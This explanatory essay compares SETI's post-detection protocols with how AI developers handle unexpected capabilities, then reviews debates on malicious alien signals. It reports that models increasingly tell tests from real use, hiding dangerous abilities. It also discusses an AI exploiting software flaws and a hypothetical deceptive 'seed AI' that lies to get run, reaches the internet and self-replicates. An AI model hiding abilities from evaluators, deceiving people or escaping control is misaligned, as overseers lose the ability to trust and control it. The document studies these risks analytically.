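# SETI's Debates on Dangerous Signals and Its Post-Detection Protocols as a Precedent for AI

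## What SETI listens for, and why rules are written before a discovery

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the branch of astronomy that looks for signs of technology beyond Earth, mostly by listening for artificial signals with radio telescopes. Astronomers have searched since 1960 and have found nothing. Since the 1980s they have also written post-detection protocols, which are rules for how to check a signal, whom to tell about it, and whether to answer. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write similar rules in case one of their systems turns out to have an ability that nobody planned. Both groups face the question of what people should agree to do before they meet an intelligence they do not understand. Whether SETI's answer can also serve AI developers depends on how alike the two situations are.

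### How a radio search works

SETI researchers look for technosignatures, which are observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used. This is the usual definition, which the International Academy of Astronautics gives in its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), the current version of the field's rules. A laser flash or waste heat from an enormous structure would count, but most searches look for a radio signal in a very narrow band of frequencies.

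This is because nature does not seem to make such signals. Gas in space emits radio waves, but its atoms and molecules move at many different speeds, which spreads the emission over a range of frequencies. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, puts the narrowest natural width at about a millionth of the signal's frequency, or roughly 1,400 hertz (cycles per second) for a signal at 1.4 gigahertz. According to *SETI@home* (2025), which presents the findings of a search that volunteers ran on their home computers, the narrowest known natural source is about 500 hertz wide. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Margot's search uses channels 3 hertz wide, and a signal that fits into one of them is far narrower than either figure.

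*The Robots are Coming* (Croft, 2026) describes the procedure at Breakthrough Listen, the largest SETI programme to date. A computer turns the telescope's recording of incoming waves into a spectrogram, a picture with frequency along one axis and time along the other. A transmission with a narrow range of frequencies shows up as a thin line. The line should slant if the transmitter is on a rotating planet that circles a star, because the transmitter's speed relative to the rotating Earth keeps changing and its frequency drifts through the Doppler effect, the same effect that lowers the pitch of a passing siren. The astronomers also point the telescope at the target for five minutes and at a comparison position for five minutes, and repeat this twice. A line that appears only while the telescope points at the target behaves like something in that part of the sky, while one that appears at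 both positions is almost always human interference, such as from a satellite or a transmitter near the telescope.

Interference is so common that some of it passes both tests by chance. Croft compares such a signal to a piece of gravel stuck in a shoe, which is like the other stones on the path except that it happened to fit the tread. Over ten years, Margot's group detected about 100 million narrow signals while observing more than 70,000 stars. Software traced 99.5% of the signals to human technology, and people traced the rest by inspecting the plots. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) reports the same result from its pilot run with the Allen Telescope Array in California.

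A search that finds nothing still limits how common detectable transmitters can be. If a fraction *f* of stars had transmitters that the telescope could pick up, the chance of finding none among *n* stars would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so an astronomer who finds none can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in *n* stars have one. After correcting for signals that the software misses, Margot calculates a limit of about 1 star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years. This limit covers only transmitters that constantly beam a signal at Earth on a very narrow range of frequencies, with over 2,000 times the effective power of the former Arecibo planetary radar. The SETI Institute (2026) has reported that turbulent plasma around a star may spread such a signal over a wider range of frequencies before it leaves the system, and that the usual searches could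 then miss it.

### Candidate and confirmed detections

A candidate is a signal that nobody has yet explained. It becomes a confirmed detection once independent checks leave extraterrestrial technology as the credible explanation. Under the Declaration, those checks should ideally include observations by more than one organisation, at several facilities and with different instruments.

*A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations* (2026) describes a typical case from FAST, the 500-metre radio telescope in China. Astronomers found a steady, drifting tone at 1148 megahertz that seemed to come from the star K2-155. It was strong in one of the receiver's two polarisations (orientations of the radio wave) and absent from the other. They then checked recordings of three other stars and found tones near the same frequency, mostly in the same polarisation.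 The tones differed in strength and drift, but interference could explain why they appeared in recordings of all four stars, while a transmitter at K2-155 could not.

After a long investigation of a signal that seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of checking into a ten-step list in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*. The steps run from making sure that the equipment worked to observing the target again with other instruments. Sheikh and colleagues prefer the term "signal-of-interest" to "candidate" for a signal at this early stage.

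Under the Declaration, a candidate becomes a confirmed detection only when the investigators agree and the discoverers judge the certainty credible. No instrument reading marks that point, so people have to decide, and they can decide too early or too late.

### A tone or a message

The easiest signal to notice, a narrowband tone, is also the worst at carrying information. To send data, a transmitter has to vary some property of the signal, such as its strength, frequency or timing, which engineers call modulation. Faster variation spreads the signal over a wider band, so a tone that stays within 3 hertz can change only a few times a second. An unvarying tone amounts to a single bit, which the SETI League, an association of amateur searchers, translates as "here I am". *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) calls such a signal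 a "dial tone" or "door bell", because the receiver learns only that technological life exists.

A modulated signal can carry much more information. The computer engineer Brian McConnell gives the example of a laser that flashes in 20 colours, about ten times a second in each. Each flash lasts 1, 2, 3 or 4 nanoseconds, which encodes two bits, and the interval between flashes has 256 possible values, which encodes eight more. That makes 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 bits a second, or 21.6 megabytes a day, enough for several thousand high-resolution pictures a year. The sender could also transmit computer programs this way.

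Michael Garrett, the astrophysicist who chairs the Academy's SETI Committee, told Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, that the impact of a detection depends a lot on whether it is a content-free signal or an actual message. Cooper concludes that a signal cannot hurt anyone if nobody can read any content in it. That seems right for harm caused by the content, which is what most fears about dangerous signals concern. It leaves out what people might do to one another on hearing the news, though Wright and colleagues think people could react quite differently to a content-free signal than to a message.

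A tone may also seem to carry no message only because the telescope is too weak to pick up the message. Cooper gives the Wow! signal, a strong burst that the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977, as a possible example. If it was artificial, it may have carried a message too faint for Big Ear to detect. Margot does not count it as narrowband, since its width does not rule out a natural source. He also expects that the discovery of a plain tone would almost certainly lead astronomers to begin large searches for broader signals close to it, where a message could be. Rules for a tone therefore have to allow for a message that turns up months or years later.

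### Listening and sending

Wright and colleagues define messaging, or METI, as the attempt to elicit contact by transmitting beacons or other invitations from Earth. They note that it is controversial and that researchers disagree on whether it continues SETI or is something separate. Listening, as SETI does, tells another civilization nothing about Earth, but a transmission cannot be recalled. Replying to a confirmed signal falls between the two, because the other civilization has already made itself known. Under the Declaration, replies should wait for international consultation, but a footnote states that the Declaration does not cover messages sent before a detection.

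### Frontier models and unexpected abilities

SETI searches for an unfamiliar intelligence, whereas AI developers build systems and then have to discover what those systems can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a frontier model, which is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units with adjustable connections. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify. Programmers never write instructions for translating a poem or finding a flaw in software. Such abilities form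 during training, and developers learn of them mainly by testing.

The standard test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers can score. Before a release, developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. These tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which good results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than a test. Understating a model's abilities is worse for safety. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. Testers can also miss an ability because they never thought to look for it. A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. If users allow it more computing time per answer, or connect it to software that lets it plan and use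 tools, it may manage tasks at which it failed before.

An anomalous capability is an ability that an AI model's developers did not expect, or that appears well ahead of the trend. As with a candidate signal, people have to work out whether it is real and what to do in the meantime. But an anomalous capability is much more likely to be real. All 100 million of Margot's signals had a human source, so an astronomer can safely presume that the next one will too. AI models keep gaining new abilities, so a developer who presumes that a surprising test result is a mistake will sometimes be badly wrong.

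### Deciding in advance

A precommitment is a decision made in advance about what to do if an event occurs. A couple who want to buy a house at auction might agree the night before to bid no more than £300,000, because they know it is hard to think clearly in an auction room. If a rival bids £310,000, the house might be worth more than they believed, or the rival might just have got carried away. They will have a few seconds to decide which, and because they want the house, they will be inclined to believe whatever lets them go on bidding.

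SETI researchers can expect the same trouble with evidence. The Academy warns in the Declaration that early findings may be incomplete or ambiguous and that further study may never settle the matter. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) discusses a related problem, how to respond to odd objects that enter the solar system from outside. It argues that without a category between "ordinary" and "confirmed", scientists tend either to ignore an anomaly until proof arrives, and so fail to gather the proof, or to make dramatic claims because the object is odd. It suggests a scale with levels in the middle, so that scientists can decide how to respond to an object before they know what it is. AI companies were in this middle position in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that some new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Several companies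 released the models with additional safeguards.

Time is short in both fields, for different reasons. In SETI, the urgency comes from rumours, which can spread in minutes while verification may take months. When the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced the current rules, Garrett said that unverified claims could set off confusion or panic in an age of deepfakes and automated misinformation. The signal itself hardly forces a quick decision, since a signal from a star hundreds of light years away has been travelling for centuries and a reply would take as long. In AI, the technology itself moves fast. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI's abilities grow rapidly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly.

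Self-interest can also lead people to read unclear evidence in the way that suits them, even when they are acting in good faith. An astronomer who announces first may become famous. Governments might want to keep the contents of a message to themselves, which Cooper considers possibly the greatest risk in SETI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that finds a worrying ability in a finished model has already spent that money.

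The couple's limit is more believable because a price is a clear trigger, and nobody can argue about whether the bidding has passed it. It helps if they name one person to bid and to stop at the limit. It helps even more if the bank will lend them nothing beyond it, because a winning bid of £310,000 would then cost them their deposit. When a precommitment has no clear trigger, people argue about whether it applies yet. If it names no one to act, everybody can wait for somebody else, and if there is no penalty for breaking it, people may keep it only while it is convenient.

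By this standard SETI's rules are weak in places. They name the discoverers as the people who should act, but the discoverers also judge whether the trigger has occurred, and there is no penalty for ignoring the rules. In *Do you speak extra-terrestrial?* (2022), which announced a research hub on the subject, the University of St Andrews called the version then in force "non-enforceable aspirations". Garrett, Denning and colleagues, who prepared the 2026 version, present it in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) as best practice for the whole community, and they decided against asking institutions to sign it. AI companies have tried to make the trigger more exact with capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop.

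One serious objection to deciding early is that people write the rule when they know least about the event. The couple, for example, may lose a house that was worth £310,000 after all. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The Academy plans to address this by supplementing the Declaration with guidelines and a code of conduct, and re-examining them periodically. That is sensible, but a rule that the Academy can change whenever it likes does not bind it much, and it will most want to change the rule just after the trigger. It would do better to set the revision dates in advance too, and to keep to the existing rule while an event is under way.

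## Could a signal infect computers by itself? Carrigan's warning and the replies

A signal might do harm even if no one understood it. A telescope would record it, and a flaw in the software that processed the recording would let the signal take control of the computer, as a virus does. Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, raised this possibility at a conference in 2002 and returned to it in papers up to 2006. Most of the computer specialists who replied thought the idea absurd. They were almost certainly right about its narrow form, a virus that works with no help from anyone on Earth, though one of their best-known replies is weaker than it looks.

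### Carrigan's case for a quarantine

Carrigan (2004), in *The Ultimate Hacker*, noted that scientists already accepted a remote chance that material from space could contaminate the Earth, and suggested that information from space might be harmful too. He was thinking partly of SETI@home, which sent its recordings in pieces to volunteers' computers. According to Sample (2005), in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, Carrigan's main concern was that a signal distributed unchecked over the internet could damage computers worldwide, intentionally or not.

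In 2006 Carrigan added that a sender could transmit large amounts of data cheaply at the speed of light, even with present technology, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006). He put a desktop operating system at about 1 gigabyte and the useful information in the human genome at about 0.05 gigabytes. He assumed a link that carries about 100 kilobits, or roughly 10 kilobytes, a second. At that rate the genome takes less than an hour and a half and the operating system about 28 hours. But a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so the same equipment ten times farther away could send only about a hundredth as much per second. The operating system would then take nearly four months, which is still short for a sender prepared to wait centuries for an answer.

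Carrigan also argued that a message could easily be too large for its purpose to be apparent. A programmer can read a page of code and say what it does, but nobody can do that with a gigabyte in an unknown language. He didn't think astronomers should presume good intentions either. He complained that scientists imagine only friendly aliens, and he had some confidence in only one standard of behaviour, the survival of the fittest.

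Carrigan therefore wanted protection in place before any signal arrived. iTnews' *ET could hack internet* reports that he called for ways to "denature" signals by removing anything that could act on a computer. He also asked SETI researchers to build a quarantine into their network to trap a damaging signal before it reached the internet. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, later made a similar proposal in io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* He suggested cutting SETI equipment off from all other networks, but admitted that this would be hard to do.

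Carrigan modeled his plan on the treatment of the first Moon rocks in 1969, according to SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). The main difficulty is that the rocks came back in one spacecraft, and whoever opened it controlled them, whereas a radio signal reaches the whole side of the Earth that faces its source. An observatory can cheaply protect itself by keeping its copy on an isolated computer, but it cannot quarantine the signal. SETI did not adopt the idea as a rule. Cooper found in January 2026 that no rule governed this risk, although the guidance on storing data safely may reduce it indirectly.

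### What signal averaging removes

Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, found Carrigan's suggestion interesting but saw little to worry about. He said that SETI's radio experiments average the signal over time and so lose any message with a high information content. He compared the averaging to a microbe filter.

The filter works because a search only has to detect unusual energy at some frequency. According to the SETI League, a typical search adds up the energy in each narrow channel for about 100 seconds, so random fluctuations in the noise cancel out. If a transmitter sent 1,000 bits a second during that time, the 100,000 bits would be reduced to a single number for each channel, from which nobody could reconstruct the message.

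But a computer has to do the averaging, and it receives the data first. In SETI@home the volunteers' computers did much of this work, so the recordings reached them before any filter could act. What protected them was the software, which treated the recordings as numbers to add up and never ran them as instructions. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student with the Berkeley SETI group, told io9 that the group's searches never decode or execute the data they receive. He conceded that the group does not check this data as rigorously as a security-conscious programmer would check data from the internet, except in SETI@home, which he said security professionals had vetted thoroughly.

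Shostak's reply would also stop working once astronomers found a signal, because they would then want the variations that averaging removes. Indiana Public Media's *E. T. Phoned. Now What?* (2019) explains that present receivers look for steady or regularly pulsing signals and would probably miss the rapid variations that carry a message. To recover those variations, engineers would have to demodulate the signal, which means following its wave closely enough to read each change. A weak signal would make this harder, but the sender would probably repeat the message. Centauri Dreams' *Is Energy a Key to Interstellar Communication?* (2013) points out that senders have to do so because they cannot know when anyone will be listening, and that a receiver can combine many imperfect copies into a reliable one.

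Astronomers may not find a message in a signal until long after they detect the first tone. By then, Garrett argues in *Beyond the Beacon* (2026), any well-equipped observatory could be recording the signal. Shostak's reply is right about a search that has found nothing, but it doesn't address Carrigan's question, which was what to do when a search succeeds.

### Leech's estimate of a blind attack

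The more serious objection is that a virus has to fit the machine and software it infects, and a distant civilization has seen neither. The security expert Bruce Schneier took the idea as a joke and, in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (Schneier, 2005), called it the most bizarre threat of its kind to date. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, records two replies from programmers. One was that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory. The other was that programming languages are peculiar to humans, so an outsider could not guess their structure.

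The separation between data and programs sometimes fails, and the Canadian security specialist Marcus Leech based his reply on a common way this happens. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. If the programmer forgot to include a check that the data fits, any excess overwrites whatever is stored next to the buffer. That may include the address where the computer will look for its next instruction. An attacker who replaces this address with exactly the right one can make the computer run part of the incoming data as a program.

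Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, asked how long a sender would need to do this blind. He made the task as easy as he could. His aliens have guessed that computers on Earth use binary, group bits into eights and have 32-bit addresses. The astronomers point a dish the size of Arecibo at them and record every bit. Even so, the aliens have to guess two things at once. Leech supposed that the memory around the buffer could have any of 10⁸ layouts, and that the new address could be any of about 10⁹. The rest is multiplication:

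- 10⁸ layouts × 10⁹ addresses = 10¹⁷ attempts
- 10¹⁷ attempts × 256 bytes each ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ bytes
- 2.6 × 10¹⁹ bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes a second ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 80 million years

On average, the right combination would come up halfway through, after 40 million years. That assumes each attempt is 256 bytes long, the shortest length Leech considered. With his longest, 4,096 bytes, trying every combination would take 1.3 billion years.

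These figures are less reliable than they look, because Leech chose the 10⁸ for the sake of argument. If the aliens had information that narrowed each guess by a factor of a thousand, 80 million years would shrink to 80. The next step does rule the attack out. After the takeover, the computer has to find a working program in the data, but the aliens do not know its instruction set, the list of codes that its processor can carry out.

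Leech estimated that a program which spreads and then does damage would need about 800 bytes, half of them for the damage. He then miscounted the possible sequences. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 400 bytes, which is about 10⁹⁶³, not 10⁹⁸⁰ as he wrote. For 800 bytes the number is about 10¹⁹²⁷, not 10²⁰⁰⁰. He guessed that a billion of the longer sequences would work. With the corrected count, a random sequence has one chance in about 10¹⁹¹⁸ of being one of them. Including the 10¹⁷ from the first step, about one attempt in 10¹⁹³⁵ would succeed. Leech's figure was one in 10²⁰⁰⁸.

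The correction improves the aliens' chances by a factor of 10⁷³ but makes no practical difference. In ten billion years at 10 kilobytes a second, they could send about 4 × 10¹⁸ attempts of 800 bytes. Leech's guess of a billion working programs could also be much too low, since there are many ways to write a program that does the same thing. But even if only 100 of the 800 bytes had to be exactly right, each attempt would have a chance of one in 256¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁴¹. Leech had also not yet counted the difficulty of spreading, which would require the program to know how computers on Earth communicate. He lists eleven other network designs people had used before most of the world settled on the internet's.

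### What the estimate rests on

All of this assumes that the sender never learns how the target works. Leech notes that human attackers learn this by reading a program's source code, by taking apart the finished program, or by trying things and watching how the computer responds. Even trial and error helps a great deal. A lock with 17 dials of ten digits has 10¹⁷ combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 170 tries. Leech's aliens get no such feedback. They have to get everything right in a single attempt, without knowing whether they succeeded.

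Distance would also make any knowledge the aliens had out of date. The security company F-Secure considered a planet 25 light years away. A virus that reached Earth in 2005 would have left the planet in 1980, when the aliens could have studied only broadcasts that left Earth by 1955. They would have had to predict fifty years of computing from early television. Carrigan argued, according to Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, that an unknown programming language is easy to work out from the text of a program. Even if that is true, the aliens would need such a text, and television in 1955 did not broadcast program text.

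Siemion conceded that a civilization with very deep knowledge of SETI's software might cause a buffer overflow, but said it would do better to attack satellite ground stations or mobile phones, which are far more numerous. A reader of Centauri Dreams concluded from the same reasoning that if a signal did work as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it came from Earth.

Leech's estimate also assumes that the aliens must break in without help from anyone on Earth. It does not apply to a message that people run willingly, because its senders would not need to exploit a software flaw or guess the type of processor.

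It also does not apply to an AI system trained on human code and text. Such a system does not have to guess that bytes have eight bits or which network design became standard. Its training data can include the source code of widely used programs, manuals for the processors that run them, and published descriptions of earlier security flaws. If its users also let it run software, it can test code, read the error messages and try again, so it gets the feedback that Leech's aliens lack. It may therefore have every kind of knowledge that Leech thought an attacker needed.

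The system may still be unable to break into a particular computer, and it may not try. But Leech himself observed that the defence against alien hackers is "security through obscurity", which relies on an attacker's ignorance and which security specialists generally hold in low regard. It works against a sender many light years away because the sender knows almost nothing about our computers. Against an AI system that has read the manuals, a computer's owner has to rely on software without exploitable flaws and on limits to what the system can reach.

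## A message containing a program that people choose to run

Aliens could send a program openly, with instructions for running it and a reason to do so, instead of breaking into our computers. This could do harm only if a dishonest sender were within range, the program were small enough to transmit, and people were willing to run it, which is the most plausible of the three conditions.

### Early versions of the idea

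In 1961, a year after the first radio search, the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot wrote a BBC television serial about such a message. In *A for Andromeda*, as Cooper describes it, astronomers receive instructions for an advanced computer. Once people have built it, the computer gives them further instructions for creating a living woman, Andromeda, and tries to take over humanity through her. According to Turchin, the characters are suspicious at first, but they want the technology too much to stop.

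Ten years later, at a conference in the Soviet Union, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that humans should send aliens a computer. American and Soviet scientists there spent an afternoon discussing how AI might revolutionise or destroy the world, according to *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024). In the Penn State SETI Symposium's *The Alien in the Machine* (2023), Charbonneau recounts that the others were discussing how to transmit a picture of a cat, and worried that it might arrive distorted or that aliens might not see as we do. Minsky replied that "we can send the cat itself", meaning a computer that held the cat's genetic code, recordings of cats and a dictionary of their behaviour. Aliens could question it directly instead of waiting years for each answer from Earth.

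The roboticist Hans Moravec described a hostile version in his book *Mind Children* (1988), in which an alien program promises its human owner new opportunities, copies itself by the million, destroys its hosts and uses their planet to send copies to others. Moravec also imagined a message with no program in it, which Turchin quotes in *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*. The message orders whoever decodes it to rebroadcast it in ten thousand directions at ten million watts, "or else". It would spread like a chain letter if enough recipients took the threat seriously.

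### Why a friendly sender might include programs

A program in a message would not show that the sender was hostile. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, argues that honest senders would have good reasons to include one. The Earth's rotation would interrupt reception, and astronomers would almost certainly tune in partway through. They could not ask for a repeat without waiting years. A careful sender would therefore add error-correcting codes, extra data that let the receiver repair damaged parts.

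The sender would also want to compress the data. McConnell's example is a photograph of the Earth from Apollo 17, which takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed and about 0.4 megabytes after heavy compression. But compressed and coded data looks like random numbers to anyone who does not know the method. The obvious solution is to include a program that unpacks the data.

The sender could start teaching the programming language with sums. A reader who sees "1 ? 2 = 3" and "4 ? 0 = 4" can work out that "?" means addition. Similar examples can introduce comparing two numbers, storing a value, or doing one thing if a condition is true and another if it is false. A few such operations are enough to write any program. Engineers on Earth could then write an interpreter, which is software that carries out each alien instruction on an ordinary computer. The aliens would therefore not need to know our instruction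 sets.

Programs can also convey things that are hard to show in pictures. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the 1,000 most significant objects in the aliens' solar system would need less than 100 kilobytes. A more capable program could hold a conversation, as Minsky wanted. Garrett told Cooper that aliens might even send a large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, and that this would give us "huge insight into their world".

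McConnell would be surprised if a transmission contained no programs. If he is right, people will have ordinary reasons to run something from a message long before anyone proposes running an alien AI. A short program that unpacks data poses little danger, because programmers can check every line. Programs that people can run but not understand are more dangerous, and McConnell notes that some AI systems built on Earth are already like this. He advises caution about where to run an alien AI. He also expects that anyone with an internet connection could join the effort to read the message, which would make that caution hard to enforce.

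### Turchin's message in five parts

Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, describes the most detailed hostile scenario. In his scenario, the message consists of a beacon, a language primer, an inducement, a design for a computer, and a program.

The beacon is something plainly artificial that astronomers can see from very far away. Turchin's example is a star inside a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects the star's light. Astronomers who looked more closely would find a weaker transmitter beside it, repeating a long message. He supposes it sends 100 bits a second and estimates that a year's transmission would be about 1 gigabit. At that rate, it would be about 3 gigabits, or 400 megabytes.

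The primer uses pictures, which the sender transmits line by line, as in early television. Turchin thinks that any species able to build a radio receiver would probably understand them, because eyes evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth. The sender then shows photographs of electronic parts, such as transistors, next to symbols for them. Turchin has no doubt that people would recognise the parts. This seems too confident, since an alien transistor might not look like a human one. But McConnell's sums teach a language without any pictures, so the plan does not depend on this step.

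The sender can use these symbols to draw the circuit of a computer. The computer can be very simple, because even a Turing machine, which only reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, can run any program if it has enough time and tape. Nobody would have to build it, since an ordinary computer can simulate it at high speed.

The program is a "seed AI", which can learn and improve itself while keeping its original goal. In his earlier draft, Turchin thought its most probable size was about 1 gigabyte, partly because the human genome holds about that much, and that a few megabytes might be enough. But a brain built from a genome needs years of experience to become useful, and a program that included the results of learning would be much larger. An AI model with a trillion adjustable connections, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Receiving it would take about 2,500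 years at 100 bits a second, or about three years at the 10 kilobytes a second that Carrigan assumed. The sender could instead transmit only a method of learning and let the program train on human data, but the recipients would then have to supply the computing power.

The inducement gives people a reason to go to this trouble. Turchin suggests four possible lies:

- The program is a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems.
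- Whoever runs it first will gain power over everyone else.
- An enemy civilization threatens the Earth, and we can join an alliance against it by building a certain installation.
- The program will connect us to a galactic internet.

Turchin expects the program, once run, to reach the internet, earn money, hire people who do not know whom they work for, and eventually turn the solar system into a transmitter for the same message.

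### Whether someone would run it

Turchin thinks the number of recipients is more dangerous than any of the lies. If one country records the message and promises not to run the program, other countries cannot check that it is keeping its promise. If the message offers power to whoever runs the program first, they will be afraid to wait. They know roughly where to point a telescope, so they can get their own copies. Even without rivalry, Turchin expects that someone among tens of thousands of people with a copy would run the program out of curiosity.

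The arithmetic supports him if the choices are independent. If each of 10,000 groups has one chance in 1,000 of running the program, the chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If each group has only one chance in 100,000, the chance that somebody runs it is still almost 10%.

The choices would not be fully independent, because a public warning or a law would affect many groups at once. More importantly, the figure of 10,000 is right only if that many groups have equipment that can run the program. A program that needed a large data centre for months might be within reach of only a few dozen companies and governments. These would be easier to watch, but they are also the most likely to see each other as rivals. Turchin's claim is therefore strong for a small program and less certain for one that has to do most of its learning after it arrives.

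### Whether dangerous messages would outnumber harmless ones

Turchin also argues that an alien message is more likely to be dangerous than the number of hostile civilizations would suggest. He calls a civilization "infected" if it has run such a program and the program now uses the civilization's resources to send out copies of itself. By his estimate, humanity spends less than a million dollars on messages to aliens, or about one hundred-millionth of its resources. An infected civilization might spend a tenth or more, as a living thing does on reproduction, and a tenth is ten million times humanity's share.

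If there are *H* healthy civilizations and *I* infected ones, and each infected one sends *R* times as much as a healthy one, the infected share of all signals is *IR* / (*IR* + *H*). With one infected civilization, ten million healthy ones and an *R* of ten million, the share is half.

This depends heavily on how much healthy civilizations spend, and Turchin's only evidence is Earth, which has barely begun to send signals. He thinks the proportion is unlikely to change much as a civilization advances. But if healthy civilizations spent one part in 100,000, which is still very little, *R* would fall to 10,000 and the infected share to about one in a thousand.

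Other simplifications make the danger look smaller. Turchin treats infected and healthy civilizations as equally rich, even though he has the infected ones dismantle planets to build transmitters. He also counts signals without asking which ones a telescope would pick up. If an infected civilization put all its effort into one transmitter ten million times as powerful as a healthy civilization's, astronomers could detect it about 3,200 times as far away, and so within a volume about 30 billion times as large. If civilizations were scattered evenly through space and one in ten million were infected, a search would find about 3,000 infected signals for every healthy one.

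The argument also requires that infected civilizations exist. Turchin says the process has to start only once and could start by accident, for instance if a harmless program sent out to gather knowledge changes as it is copied. But an infection grows only if each victim infects more than one other civilization on average. Turchin himself thinks a civilization is vulnerable for just a few decades, between inventing radio telescopes and building its own powerful AI. Before this period it cannot receive the message, and afterwards its AI might recognise the trick.

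An example in his draft shows how demanding this is. A sender in the Andromeda galaxy, whose distance he puts at 2 million light years, has ships that travel at half the speed of light. Its message would reach us 2 million years before its ships (Turchin writes 1 million, which is a slip). If our vulnerable period could have come at any time in the Earth's history, which he rounds to 5 billion years, the chance that it falls within those 2 million years is about 1 in 2,500. The sender would need about 2,500 planets like ours in the Milky Way to expect one victim. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, expect fewer than one civilization per galaxy. On that view, Turchin's ten million healthy civilizations would be spread over more than ten million galaxies, and most of their signals would be extremely faint.

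Turchin's argument also implies that signals from infected civilizations should be the easiest to find, because these civilizations would be much louder than healthy ones. He acknowledges that selection among such messages would favour strong ones, and that we do not observe them. Searches have covered too little to rule out a faint message, but the loud transmitters his argument depends on must be rare, distant or absent.

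### How far a message can outrun a ship

A sender gains little from a deceptive message if it can arrive just as quickly itself. In 2022 Matthew Barnett, a writer on risks to humanity's future, examined this using a model by the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues, in which some civilizations expand without limit and transform the space they occupy. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) traces the approach to S. Jay Olson, who had modelled such civilizations since 2015 using only the rate at which they appear and the speed at which they spread.

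If a civilization begins to broadcast and expand at the same moment, its signals fill a sphere that grows at the speed of light, *c*, and its ships fill a smaller sphere inside it that grows at speed *v*. Only planets between the two surfaces can receive a message before the ships arrive. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so this exposed region makes up 1 − (*v*/*c*)³ of the larger sphere. That is 87.5% if the ships travel at half the speed of light, 27.1% at 90% (Barnett gives 28.1%, but 0.9³ is 0.729), and about 3% at 99%. The chance that the Earth is exposed also depends on how many such civilizations there are and when they began.

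Fast expansion is a strong reason to doubt the danger of messages containing programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to Turchin that a superintelligent AI would spread by tiny probes at almost the speed of light, so it would have no reason to send messages. Barnett cites calculations by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that fusion rockets could allow expansion at 80% of the speed of light, and electromagnetic launchers at 99%. Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that rapid expansion would leave SETI very little time to succeed between the arrival of an expanding civilization's first light and the arrival of the civilization itself.

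Turchin replies that probes also have to accelerate, slow down, survive collisions with dust and stop to copy themselves. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident of expansion above 0.9*c*. Turchin also objects that Yudkowsky's argument would count against SETI as a whole. That is true, but it does not save Turchin's scenario, because if there are no signals to detect, there are no dangerous ones. Even a modest delay between a signal and the probes that follow it could matter to a civilization in their path. In an example from the discussion of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a ship crosses the 2.5 million light years between the Earth and the Andromeda galaxy at 90% of the speed of light and arrives about 280,000 years after a radio message.

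The other main objection is that we should already have noticed the sender. In Hanson's model, the region a nearby expanding civilization controls would often look larger than the full Moon. Turchin notes that the Galaxy Zoo project, in which volunteers sort galaxies by shape, has made some 50 million classifications without finding an artificial pattern. A civilization that wanted attention could also build a beacon bright enough for ordinary sky surveys to detect.

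Barnett answers that a hostile sender might not want to be detected too early. If the physicist Karl Jansky, who first detected radio waves from space in the early 1930s, had found an alien program, nobody could have run it, and people would have had years to study it and agree on what to do. A sender might therefore design a message that only a civilization with modern computers could detect. Barnett admits that this is hard to believe. The idea also conflicts with Turchin's selection argument, in which dangerous messages dominate because their senders are so loud.

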